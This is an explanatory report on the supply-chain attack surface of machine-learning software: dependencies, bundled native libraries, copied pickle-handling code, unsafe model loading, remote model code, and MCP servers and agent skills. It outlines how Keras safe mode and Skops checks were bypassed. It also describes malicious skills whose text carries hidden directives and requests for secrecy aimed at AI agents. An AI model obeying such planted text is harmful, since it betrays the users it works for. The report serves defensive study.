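# The attack surface of machine-learning software: finding and ranking the libraries that attackers can enter through

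## What an attack surface is, and how machine-learning software is put together

An attack surface is the collection of points at which an attacker can put data, code or commands into a software system, or take data out of it. The idea comes from ordinary software security, but it matters a great deal for machine-learning systems because they rely heavily on other people's code. A team that makes a chatbot or a document search tool writes a fairly small program of its own and installs open-source packages, reusable code that other people publish, to handle most tasks, such as fetching files, cutting text into pieces, running the model and answering requests over a network. Even small projects may depend on hundreds of outside packages, according to *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026). Any of these packages can contain a mistake that an attacker can use, or suddenly become malicious if somebody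 steals its maintainer's password.

### Points of entry and how to weigh them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as "the set of points on the boundary of a system" where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. These include entry points such as network interfaces, file parsers and update channels.

By that definition, software can have an attack surface without having any mistakes in its code, though people often confuse the two. A flaw is a weakness that someone can exploit. An attack is an attempt to exploit a flaw or to get in some other way, such as with a stolen password. Damage is the harm that results, such as stolen keys or a stopped service. If a web page accepts PDF uploads, the upload form is part of the attack surface even if the PDF parser behind it is perfect. If the parser misreads a length field,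 that is a flaw. A file crafted to trigger the flaw is an attack, and the theft of the customer database is the damage. Patching the parser removes the flaw but doesn't shrink the attack surface, because the form still accepts uploads. Removing the form would shrink the attack surface, but the parser would still have the flaw.

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's attack opportunities instead of its bugs, in order to tell whether one version of a system is more secure than another. Their team tried this on seven versions of Windows. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, considered the early measurements ad hoc and replaced them with a formal method. It sorts the things an attacker can use into three sets:

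- $M$, the entry and exit points. In this narrower sense these are the program's functions that receive data from outside or send data out. A function counts as a direct entry point if it takes the data from the outside itself, and as an indirect one if another function hands the data on to it, as when a web server passes a login name to its authentication module.
- $C$, the channels, meaning the connections through which an outsider reaches the program, such as a network socket.
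- $I$, the untrusted data items. These are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that both the attacker and the program can touch.

Simply counting the members of each set would mislead, Manadhata and colleagues argued, because some are much more useful to an attacker than others. So each member gets a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker must spend. Damage potential depends on the kind of thing: for a function, the privilege it runs with; for a channel, how freely its protocol lets data through; for a stored item, its type, since a file can contain executable code and some other kinds of record cannot. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker has to acquire first. Adding up the weights in each set gives three numbers:

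$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} der_m(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} der_c(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} der_d(d) \right\rangle$$

Here $der$ is the damage potential-effort ratio. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an analyst scores ordinary privilege as 4 and administrator privilege as 10, and scores effort as 1 for a function that anyone can call and 5 for one that only an administrator can call. A public upload function with ordinary privilege contributes 4/1 = 4. A maintenance function with administrator privilege that only administrators can call contributes 10/5 = 2. The first sum is then 6, and most of it comes from the less privileged function, whereas a plain count would give each function a weight of 1.

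Manadhata and colleagues applied the method to two mail servers and two file-transfer programs, and checked its steps using a survey of twenty expert system administrators and two years of Microsoft's security bulletins. They interpret a large measurement as implying that any flaws in the software will probably take less effort to exploit and do more harm, but not that there are many flaws.

### From one program to a web of packages

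The measure was meant for comparing versions of one program, or programs that do the same job. It is hard to apply to packages that depend on one another, partly because of how the team looked for entry points. They found direct ones by searching source code for calls to particular input functions of the C library, but had no tool that could trace data from one function to the next. As a result, they identified only some of the mail servers' indirect entry points and none of the file-transfer programs'. This search tends to miss libraries several steps down from the application, which nearly always receive the attacker's data through other code. The weights are also of limited help, because code that an application loads into its own process normally runs with that process's privilege. A trivial text helper and a complicated PDF parser can therefore get the same score for damage potential.

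The bigger gap is that in the 2007 model, the system's code stays fixed while the attacker sends data in or gets data out. Somebody who publishes a malicious update changes the code itself. One could stretch the model by treating the public package store as a neighbouring system and the installer as an entry point. But the effort term would then have to measure how well an outside maintainer protects a password, which can't be learned from the application's source code.

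Recent work on packages mostly relies on counts instead. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, treats every package that a project implicitly trusts as a potential attack surface, and counts how many packages projects bring in across ten programming ecosystems. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) uses four counts: installed packages, lines of third-party code, known flaws and maintainer accounts. These are easy to collect, and counting maintainer accounts includes people the 2007 measure leaves out, whose stolen credentials would be enough to let an attacker in. But simple counts assume that every item matters equally, an assumption that Manadhata and colleagues warned about.

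### Packages, versions and the build pipeline

Python is the main language of machine learning. A Python package here means a versioned archive file that a user downloads and installs, though programmers also use the word for a folder of importable code, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*. A registry is a public store of packages. Python's default registry is PyPI, where any developer can publish; JavaScript's counterpart is npm. PyPI held over 743,000 packages in March 2026, according to bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth*, a security guide by a maintainer of several Python packaging tools.

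A project usually gives a range of acceptable versions for each package it needs, rather than one exact version. For example, `flask>=2.0` means version 2.0 or newer of Flask, a web framework. Version resolution turns these ranges into one set of exact versions that work together. It has to cover the packages the project names, the packages those need, and so on. pip's *Dependency Resolution* page describes how pip, Python's standard installer, does this. pip picks the newest version of the requested package, reads that version's requirements, and picks the newest version of each of those. It continues until two choices conflict, then backtracks and tries an older version. The page's example is a toy package called tea, whose requirements include a spoon and a cup. The newest cup does not fit the chosen spoon, and the sample output shows pip downloading eleven versions of cup while looking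 for one that does.

In the worst case, the installer has to try every combination of versions, and pip stops with an error if none works. Astral's *Resolver internals*, the documentation of a newer installer called uv, classes the problem as NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Both installers also prefer recent versions, which matters more for security. If a project leaves its version ranges open and resolves them afresh at each installation, its next build can include a release published an hour earlier.

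A lock file closes that gap by recording the outcome of resolution. It lists the chosen version of every package, including those the project never named, along with a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed a standard lock file for Python, `pylock.toml`, after at least five tools had created their own formats, and the Python community accepted it in March 2025. An installer that reads the file skips resolution, fetches the listed files and checks their hashes. The hash matters even when the version number is fixed, because PyPI forbids replacing a file but allows a maintainer to add files to an existing version, for instance to support another operating system. An attacker with the maintainer's account could do the same. A lock file doesn't protect a team that locked a version that was already malicious, because the malicious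 file matches the recorded hash.

A CVE number, such as CVE-2024-22195, is a public identifier for a particular software flaw. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, authorises software makers, researchers and others to assign the numbers. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw in shared code gets a single number, no matter how many products contain that code. So one number for a flaw in a popular library can cover thousands of affected applications, and the record need not name them all.

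The last term is the build pipeline, the automated steps and tools that test, package, sign and publish software. Pipelines run whenever a developer changes the code. They often hold the passwords and access tokens needed to publish software, which makes them worth attacking in their own right. In September 2025, according to bernat.tech, attackers injected code into the pipelines of more than 570 repositories and stole over 3,300 secrets, including tokens for publishing to PyPI and npm.

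### The layers of a machine-learning stack

Studies of language-model software commonly divide it into layers. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) uses three. The data layer manages and processes data, and includes the frameworks that look up documents for a model. The model layer covers the model itself, and the application layer deals with users and outside systems. Of the 529 CVE numbers in that study, about 7% fell in the data layer, 43% in the model layer and 50% in the application layer, though the model and application layers each had roughly seven per project. Other papers draw the layers differently. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) puts datasets, computing hardware and development tools together in an infrastructure layer. Some parts of the software have also been studied much less than others. *Lifting the Veil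 on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found 218 works on the risks of data, models, prompts and code, but only 8 on the tools that build and deploy them. Data and code are also hard to separate, because a downloaded model can come with code that runs when a program loads it (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

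### A worked example

A hypothetical company lets its customers upload documents and ask questions about them. Its developers choose three packages. The first is a client for an LLM gateway, software that passes requests to several language-model providers and often holds the API keys for all of them. The second is a retrieval framework, which finds passages relevant to a question. The third is an inference server, which loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests, so the company can handle some questions on its own machines. These three packages depend on other packages.

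| Component | Required by | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway client | The service, retrieval framework | HTTP client, tokeniser |
| Retrieval framework | The service | Gateway client, HTTP client, PDF parser |
| Inference server | The service | Tokeniser, numerical library |
| HTTP client (sends web requests) | Gateway client, retrieval framework | None |
| Tokeniser (cuts text into the units a model reads) | Gateway client, inference server | None |
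| PDF parser | Retrieval framework | None |
| Numerical library | Inference server | None listed |

The developers asked for three packages and got seven. That ratio is ordinary or even low, since installing Flask alone also brings in seven packages, counting Flask itself. The numerical library's installation file adds an eighth piece of code, a native library (compiled machine code) that the package's requirements do not mention. A security scanner in the build pipeline compares the installed versions with a database of known flaws. The scanner never becomes part of the running service, but it runs in the same environment as any credentials the pipeline holds.

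The gateway client and the inference server both depend on the tokeniser. A Python environment can hold only one version of a package at a time, so if they share one environment, they must use the same version of the tokeniser, and any flaw in that version affects both.

### Two ways in

An attacker can get into this service by sending malicious input to legitimate code. For example, someone uploads a PDF containing a malformed table, the retrieval framework passes the file to the parser, and a bug in the parser lets the file's author run commands on the company's machine. The attacker needs both a flaw and a way to get outside data to the flawed code. CVE-2024-22195 was a real flaw of this kind in Jinja2, a Python library that fills in web page templates. Versions before 3.1.3 let malicious input add attributes to a page, so if an application passed visitors' text to the affected function,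 an attacker's script could run in other people's browsers.

The other way is hostile code, delivered as an update. The attacker steals the tokeniser maintainer's credentials and publishes a new version with a few extra lines that copy out every password they can find. If the service has an open version range and no lock file, its next installation picks up that version. The attacker needs neither an upload form nor a mistake in any package. This happened to Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, in December 2024, when attackers obtained its PyPI upload token and put a cryptocurrency miner into four versions. *Software Supply Chain Smells* also lists tampering with build and release infrastructure as a route. The invented service's scanner is as exposed to a hostile update as its tokeniser, because somebody else updates it too.

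The CVE Program forbids counting general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, and says only that a legitimate product modified to be malicious "may" count as one. A hijacked release can therefore go without a CVE number, and a scanner that checks only for CVEs will not flag it.

The remedies also conflict, because the usual advice for a known flaw is to update quickly, while waiting helps protect against a hijacked release. To guard against hijacked releases, bernat.tech suggests that organisations with their own internal copy of the registry hold new versions back for seven days so that other people find the malware first. Unless someone makes an exception, this also delays a fix for the PDF parser.

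## What counts as a dependency

Malicious input and hostile updates both get into the invented document service through code that its developers did not write. The amount of such code depends on what counts as a dependency. On the narrowest definition, a dependency is a package that a project names in its requirements, usually in a file called `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml`. The service's file lists the gateway client, the retrieval framework and the inference server. This definition is easy to apply and covers only packages that someone on the team chose, but it misses most of what can change how the service behaves. For each of the harder cases, it helps to ask what lets the dependency act on the system and whether someone reading the requirements file would know it is there.

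### Packages nobody asked for by name

The tokeniser and the PDF parser are transitive dependencies, which pip installs because other packages need them. They run in the same process as the gateway client, so they can read the same API keys. A lock file lists them even though the requirements file doesn't, and hardly anyone disputes that they count as dependencies.

They also bring version ranges that the team didn't choose. *PyPitfall* (2025) analysed the metadata of 378,573 packages on PyPI and found that 141,044 of them, about 37%, accept at least one dependency version with a known flaw. Pip normally installs the newest version that fits, so a flawed one usually ends up on a machine only if another requirement or an old lock file holds the version back.

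Optional packages are somewhat harder to identify. A Python package can declare groups of additional requirements, called extras, which pip installs only on request. If the retrieval framework kept its PDF parser in an extra, the developers would write something like `retrieval-framework[pdf]`, and a reader could guess that it installs a PDF parser but not which one. Some packages instead check at startup whether another package is present and use it if so. Two machines with identical requirements files can then run different code, because something unrelated installed the optional package on one of them.

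### Native libraries inside Python packages

Packages for numerical work and images do much of their computing in compiled languages such as C++. PyPI distributes them as wheels, archives of ready-built files that pip only has to unpack. A Linux wheel has to work on many versions of Linux, so the packaging standard limits which system libraries it may rely on. If a package needs any other library, the person building the wheel copies it in, often with auditwheel. The copy then runs inside the application's process.

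The image package Pillow contains 16 bundled libraries, according to *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025), a standard for describing bundled code that the Python community accepted in April 2025. Common scanning tools detected none of them, because Python's package metadata had no place to list them. The security company Endor Labs named components like these "phantom dependencies" in 2023, according to a white paper by Larson (2025). Phantom dependencies can also be Python code. Python's packaging tools, for example, sometimes include copies of other Python projects, because the tools have to work before anything else can be installed.

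Few packages bundle native libraries, but many depend on those that do. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI. Only 1,878 of them bundled native libraries, but these affected 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies. One of the paper's examples is igraph, a package for analysing networks, which contains a copy of the XML parser libxml2 taken from Red Hat Linux. Another package, scppin, requires igraph, so installing scppin on a Debian machine also installs Red Hat's libxml2. Debian's security updates replace the system's own copy of libxml2 but not the one inside igraph.

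You can't always tell from a bundled library's version number whether it has a flaw, because Linux distributors often repair an old version without moving to a newer one. Alexopoulos and colleagues found 70 packages that bundled PCRE2, a text-matching library. In 61 of them, the version number was in the range affected by one known flaw, but only two lacked the fix. For HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, all 47 packages that looked vulnerable from the version number were vulnerable, since none had taken their copy from a Linux distribution. The team checked one flaw in each of ten common libraries and found 39 packages whose latest release contained a flawed copy that the package's own Python code could reach. Together, those packages had over 47 million downloads a month.

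### Code copied from another project

Developers sometimes copy a file from another project instead of installing that project as a package. The copied file runs with all of the new program's privileges, but no requirements file records where it came from. *ShadowMQ*, a report by Oligo Security, which sells software monitoring, describes how this kind of copying spread a serious flaw between inference servers. The report appeared in November 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025).

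The flaw concerned the messages that the parts of an inference server send to one another. To send a Python object, a program serialises it, or turns it into a string of bytes, and the receiver turns the bytes back into an object. Formats such as JSON can hold only plain data like numbers, text and lists. Pickle, the format built into Python, can hold almost any object, and rebuilding an arbitrary object may require calling functions. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that a pickle therefore contains instructions as well as data, and that Python carries them out during loading. Whoever writes the pickle chooses those instructions, so the format is fine between processes that trust each other but dangerous if a stranger can send the message.

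In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack received messages through a convenience function of the messaging library ZeroMQ that unpickles whatever arrives. The connection didn't require senders to identify themselves, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the server. The researchers then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, in the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang, and in Modular's Max Server. SGLang's version of the file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's report gives less evidence of copying for Meta and NVIDIA, whose developers may have chosen the same function independently.

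Every project had to make its own repair:

| Project | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that messages are authentic | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data format | June 2025 |

SGLang's fixes were still incomplete when Oligo published, and Sarathi-Serve, a research server from Microsoft, had none.

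No dependency graph would have linked these flaws. In such a graph, each package is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first package requires the second. The file copied from vLLM is part of SGLang, so the graph has no arrow for it. Even if SGLang also listed vLLM as a requirement, upgrading vLLM would fix the installed package but not the copied file. The graph could show that all the servers use ZeroMQ's Python library, but that library worked as designed, and many programs use it without calling the function involved. A flaw in a shared package would have received one CVE number, whereas this one received four, for four projects. A scanner that looks for vLLM's CVE checks which version of vLLM is installed and does not examine the code inside SGLang.

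SGLang had more flaws of the same kind. In March 2026 CERT/CC described two, which version 0.5.10 fixed. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another in July, when no patch was available. By then the maintainers had begun moving to a safer format, though pickle was still the default. These flaws were in other parts of the program, so a search for the file copied from vLLM might not have found them.

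### Tools in the build pipeline

A build tool has access to the pipeline's credentials and can alter the files that go into the finished software. This access made Trivy, a widely used security scanner, worth compromising in 2026. The service's requirements file would normally omit its scanner, which the developers set up in the pipeline's configuration.

Build tools can also add flaws without any attacker. A command in igraph's pipeline configuration installed libxml2 on the build machine, and auditwheel then copied it into the wheel. Many Linux wheels come from a standard build image based on CentOS 7, which stopped receiving security fixes in June 2024. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that wheels built on that image since then can inherit unpatched libraries, even if the package's own source code is up to date. Locking the build tool to one version, a common precaution against hostile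 updates, makes this worse because it also locks in the build image and its old libraries. The researchers suggest updating the image's libraries before each build, although this makes it harder to produce exactly the same file twice.

### Model files that run code

A model file holds the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and often a description of the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them. Many model files are pickles, so although they look like data, loading one can run code for the same reason that receiving a message could in vLLM. The service's requirements file lists the library that loads the model but not the model itself.

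Several machine-learning libraries offer a loading option that is supposed to be safe. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether such options work. They assumed an attacker who could only publish a malicious model file or send it to someone privately. They compared the file formats and documented protections of five popular frameworks and five model-sharing hubs, then studied the source code of two tools presented as both safe and able to store a complete model. These were the "safe mode" of Keras, a deep-learning library, and Skops, which stores models made with the library scikit-learn. They found three previously unknown flaws in each, and all six let a model file run arbitrary code on the computer that loaded it.

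Keras models can contain Lambda layers, which hold arbitrary Python code. Keras's documentation warned about this risk, and safe mode refused to load such code from files in the current format. But safe mode didn't stop a model file from referring to functions outside Keras, which the loader would then run. After Keras restricted loading to a list of trusted modules, the researchers showed that an attacker could use a model file to misuse functions within Keras itself, including one that switches safe mode off. For files in an older format, the safe setting had no effect, and Keras gave no warning.

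Skops asks the user to approve unfamiliar object types before it loads a model. Two of its flaws allowed it to run something different from what it had checked and shown to the user. The third was in a feature that generates a model's documentation. If the file wasn't in Skops's own format, this feature silently switched to a pickle-based loader. Both projects have since fixed the flaws, but in the researchers' download figures, Keras releases from 2023 were still more popular than most newer ones.

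Keras's current format and Skops both describe the model in JSON, which can't run anything by itself. The danger comes from the loader, which turns the description back into Python objects and function calls. The more kinds of model a format can express, the more the loader must be able to do. ONNX allows only a fixed set of operations, which gives an attacker far fewer options, but it suits running a finished model better than training one. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting accepts only numbers and a few simple types, so the user must get the code for the architecture separately, possibly from the same untrusted source. Digregorio and colleagues didn't search ONNX or `weights_only` for new flaws, so their results don't show that either is secure.

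They also uploaded their six test files to Hugging Face, a model-sharing hub that scans uploads. It labelled three of them unsafe and two safe, and never finished scanning the sixth. The two labelled safe were in the Skops format, which none of the hub's scanners supported. The hub also marked harmless Keras models as unsafe because they contained a Lambda layer.

The word "safe" seems to reassure people more than it should. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with a Keras example rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on, and the number worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. The participants were recruited through social media and direct contacts, so they may not be typical. But Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and that "models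 are code".

### Code fetched from a model repository

Some models come with ordinary Python files, which can run code without a pickle. A new architecture may use calculations that no installed library contains, so its developers put the code next to the weights in a model repository. The loading library downloads these files and runs them if the user allows it, for example by setting `trust_remote_code=True` in Hugging Face's transformers library. The code then runs with the same privileges as the program that loaded the model. The requirements file lists transformers but not the model repository, which is named in the line of code that loads the model.

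Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, looked for repositories with a custom-code tag or with files whose names the loading libraries recognise. They found 36,697 among the 2.1 million on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. The number was growing quickly, with 4,898 new ones in April 2025. All 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub relied on custom code.

Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly for a minor weakness in how the code checks for errors. But a scan covers only the files present when it runs. Someone who steals the repository owner's password can replace them later, and a program that always downloads the latest version of the model will run the replacements after its next download. Setting the program to download one exact revision prevents this, much as a lock file does for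 packages.

### Tool servers and skills for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects actions, such as searching a database or editing a file. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called an MCP server provides a set of tools and a written description of each. The agent passes these descriptions to the model, which selects the tools to call and when to call them, whereas with an ordinary library the developers' own code determines which functions run. An MCP server can therefore affect the system through both the code it runs and the wording of its descriptions.

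Python projects have a standard place to list packages, but there is no standard place to list MCP servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use MCP servers. About 85% listed their servers in a file, but the file had no standard name. Only 37.2% required a person to approve a tool call before it ran.

A server can also change while its name stays the same. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 40.6% had at some point changed what they advertised without changing any identifier. That figure includes rewritten descriptions, many of which are presumably harmless. The 370 servers that moved their network address to a different host are more worrying, because the protocol doesn't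 notify clients of the move. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it wouldn't show a change in what a tool does.

Skills record their dependencies even less formally. A skill is a folder of instructions for an agent, built around a text file called `SKILL.md`, sometimes with scripts. Skills have no standard way of declaring what they need, and a sentence in the instructions may be the only sign that a skill relies on a package or on another skill. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills in *Skills Are Not Islands* and built a tool to recover these links from the text. About 73% of the PyPI packages it found came in through other skills, so reading only the first skill would not have revealed them. People also share skills as plain copies, which lose their version and origin. The same might have happened to the file that SGLang took from vLLM without its comment.

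A skill's text can do harm even without code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 157 confirmed malicious skills and found 632 weaknesses. Of these, 84.2% were in `SKILL.md`, where attackers had written text such as hidden directives and requests for secrecy. A scanner that looks only at packages and scripts would miss most of these weaknesses. Malicious skills seem to be rare, however. *MalSkills* (2026) gives the number of skills scanned as 98,380, so about 0.16% were confirmed malicious.

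### A working definition

As these cases suggest, a dependency is anything a team relies on whose authors are outside the team and can change what the system does. The words "relies on" exclude input. A customer who uploads a PDF also influences the service, but the team never meant to take instructions from that customer, whereas it installs a skill so that the agent will follow it. Copied code doesn't fit the definition neatly. The developers of vLLM can't change the file inside SGLang, so they can't send it a hostile update. But the code they wrote determined how SGLang would read its messages, and a team that installs SGLang relies on SGLang's maintainers to fix the copy.

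Suppose the invented service also loads a model from a hub and uses a tool server to look up orders. Its dependencies would then include these:

| Item | Who can change it | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway client | Its maintainers | Requirements file |
| Tokeniser | Its maintainers | Lock file |
| Native library inside the numerical library | Whoever builds the wheel | The wheel's contents |
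| Message code copied into the inference server | The server's maintainers | At best, a comment in the source |
| Security scanner | Its maintainers | Pipeline configuration |
| Model and its loading code | The repository's owner | The code that loads the model |
| Order-lookup tool server | Its operator | The application's settings |

An obvious objection is that nobody could finish this list. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) argues that anyone who controls a step in the software supply chain may be able to sabotage what comes after it, and applies this to the random number generators used in training. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) makes a similar case for prompt templates and configuration files, which also shape a model's output and which teams rarely verify. The operating system, the compiler and the cloud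 provider also count as dependencies. A definition this broad doesn't tell a team where to start, and it is useless for comparing two systems because two analysts would stop listing at different points.

The objection seems right for counting. Packages have names, versions and declared requirements, so two people can count them and get the same number, and the count is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole attack surface. The wide definition is more useful for deciding what to ask about, and a team can apply it without tracing everything each item depends on. Larson recommends that bills of materials record "known unknowns", components that someone knows are present but can't fully describe. The order-lookup server would be one. The team can write down its name, address and operator, but not which packages it uses, because those are on somebody else's machine.

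## Whether more libraries mean a larger attack surface

According to a common argument, machine-learning software becomes easier to attack as the number of libraries grows. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. More packages exist than before.
2. Projects install more of them.
3. Each installed package adds some chance of a compromise.
4. Nothing offsets that added chance.

There are more packages than before, and there is some evidence that projects install more of them. Each package adds some risk, but the amount varies so much that counting packages can mislead. The argument that more libraries mean a larger attack surface is weakest in assuming that nothing offsets this risk.

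### Growth of the registry

*PyPitfall* reports 178,592 packages on PyPI in 2019 and 627,810 in July 2025. The number was above 743,000 in March 2026, according to bernat.tech, and PyPI's front page showed 941,507 projects late that year. The number therefore grew 50% in about a year and a half from July 2025, and growth seems to be speeding up. PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects in all of 2025, while the registry gained nearly 200,000 in roughly the nine months after March 2026.

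Growth in machine-learning packages is harder to measure, and package names give only a rough idea of it. *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), by piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, covered 736,344 packages with at least one version. The word "mcp" appeared in 13,420 names, more often than "python" did. Most of those packages must be very new, since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from late 2024. "Ai" appeared 3,914 times and "agent" 2,391 times. Together, the three words account for less than 3% of the registry, but this surely undercounts machine-learning packages, because names like Ultralytics contain none of them.

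This growth doesn't by itself enlarge the attack surface of the invented document service. A package on PyPI can't affect the company's machines until something installs it, and most packages never become anyone's dependency. *PyPitfall* found only 57,767 different packages in the dependency trees of 378,573 packages, though the true number is probably higher because it couldn't work out the trees of another 237,693. Registry growth matters to a project mainly when somebody installs the wrong package by mistake, which coding assistants can make more likely.

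### Whether projects install more

Most measurements of projects cover a single point in time. bernat.tech reports that the average project has more than 50 transitive dependencies, but gives no figure for five years ago.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a trend. It covers 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Its percentages imply that human authors added about 30,000 dependencies and removed about 24,000, while AI coding agents added about 24,000 and removed about 16,000. These projects therefore seem to be accumulating dependencies, although maintainers reject some pull requests and some additions may belong to new projects.

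It is unclear how much the agents contribute. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 agent pull requests from the same collection and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency (2.8% in Python). The total was 2,128 additions, less than a tenth of the number implied by Singla and colleagues' percentages. The two teams covered different sets of languages, and Twist and Zhang ignored lock files. These differences may not explain such a large gap, so the direction of the trend is more believable than any particular rate.

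### What each package adds

The simplest model gives every package the same chance $p$ of compromise in a year and treats the packages as independent. A single package gets through the year safely with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them do so with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With an illustrative $p$ of 0.001, this gives 0.7% for the seven packages in the invented service, 4.9% for 50 packages, and 18.1% for 200. The risk rises slightly more slowly than the number of packages, because a year with two compromises counts only once.

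The result depends about as much on $p$ as on $n$. If $p$ were 0.0001, 200 packages would give only 2.0%. The chance of compromise also varies between packages. Suppose one of the 50 has a 5% chance, perhaps because its maintainer reuses an old password. The total rises to 9.5%, the same as for 100 ordinary packages. Removing that one package would reduce the risk about as much as removing 50 ordinary ones, but the package count would fall only from 50 to 49.

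Assuming that packages are compromised independently is worse, because one theft can affect many packages. Suppose that ten people maintain the 50 packages, five each, and that each person has a 0.001 chance of losing their account. The chance of at least one theft falls to 1.0%, but every theft now compromises five packages. Having several maintainers per package raises the chance, since an attacker can enter through any of their accounts.

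A single attack campaign can affect packages whose maintainers have no connection to each other. In July 2025, according to bernat.tech, attackers emailed PyPI maintainers from the lookalike domain pypj.org and passed the stolen logins on to the real site, so victims thought they had logged in normally. In November, a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread mainly through npm, also stole PyPI tokens because some projects kept credentials for both registries in the same repository.

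Suppose we change the model so that campaigns happen in one year out of ten. Each package has a 1% chance of compromise in a campaign year and none in other years, so its average chance of compromise is still 0.001 a year.

| Packages | Independent packages | With campaigns, averaged over ten years | In a campaign year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 8.7% | 86.6% |

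For the same average, the simple formula overstates how often something goes wrong and understates how bad a bad year can be. It also exaggerates the benefit of a shorter list. Cutting the list from 200 packages to 50 divides the risk by 3.7 if packages are independent, but only by 2.2 in the campaign version. Campaigns probably raise the average as well, since emailing a thousand maintainers takes an attacker little more effort than emailing one.

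### What offsets the risk

A newly requested package often needs packages that the project already has. If the invented service added a web-search tool that needed the HTTP client and the tokeniser, pip would install one new package rather than three.

The formula also counts compromises at any time in the year, including those that don't harm a team because it never installs the bad version. A lock file and a week's wait before accepting new releases keep out most of the malicious releases that other people spot within days. These precautions work about as well for 200 packages as for 50.

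The main offset to the attack surface a library adds is that it replaces code the team would otherwise write. If the team dropped the service's PDF parser, it would have to either give up reading PDFs or write a new parser, which could have flaws of its own.

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* tests how far a team could get without outside libraries by building zerodep, a collection of 44 single-file Python modules that use only the standard library, the code that comes with Python. Most of the modules imitate a popular package. Language models drafted them, automated tests compared their output with the originals', and a developer reviewed them. The 39 libraries that zerodep can replace bring in 88 packages, 128 maintainer accounts and 1.46 million lines of code. The 88 packages seem to include the 39 libraries, because the method counts everything that pip installs.

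The study counts all of these numbers as zero after the replacements, which understates the remaining exposure. Anyone who copies a zerodep module relies on zerodep's maintainers, and the project's command-line tool can fetch their latest version, so it is also an update channel. The encryption module is fast only when it uses OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program that is missing from the counts. Relying on one project instead of 128 accounts is still a large reduction, but the replacements removed no known flaws, because the original libraries had none at the versions tested.

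The study also didn't measure how many security flaws the new code contains. It ran some modules against tests that the models had not seen. The YAML module passed 67 of 67, the Markdown module 80 of 110 and the retry module 7 of 36. The paper attributes the failures mostly to vague specifications, which let the models choose different function or parameter names, so they aren't necessarily bugs. But they do show that when new code passes its own tests, that is weak evidence that it's correct. Private code also has fewer reviewers. If thousands of companies use a PDF parser, somebody may report a flaw in it, and once the flaw has a CVE number, everyone's scanners can look for it. A flaw in a parser that only one company uses may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

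Rewriting also has practical limits. The collection leaves out NumPy and PyTorch, whose speed comes from compiled code, and its image module is 7 to 45 times slower than Pillow. In the invented service, the numerical library and the inference server would have to stay. A small library with a narrow job, such as retrying failed requests, is a much better candidate. Replacing the PDF parser seems unwise, even if a language model could write a new one in an afternoon, because the parser handles complicated files from strangers.

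### Versions chosen by coding assistants

A language model that writes a program also writes its import statements, and sometimes version numbers. A coding agent can also edit the requirements file or run pip itself, so the developer may accept a package without deciding to use it.

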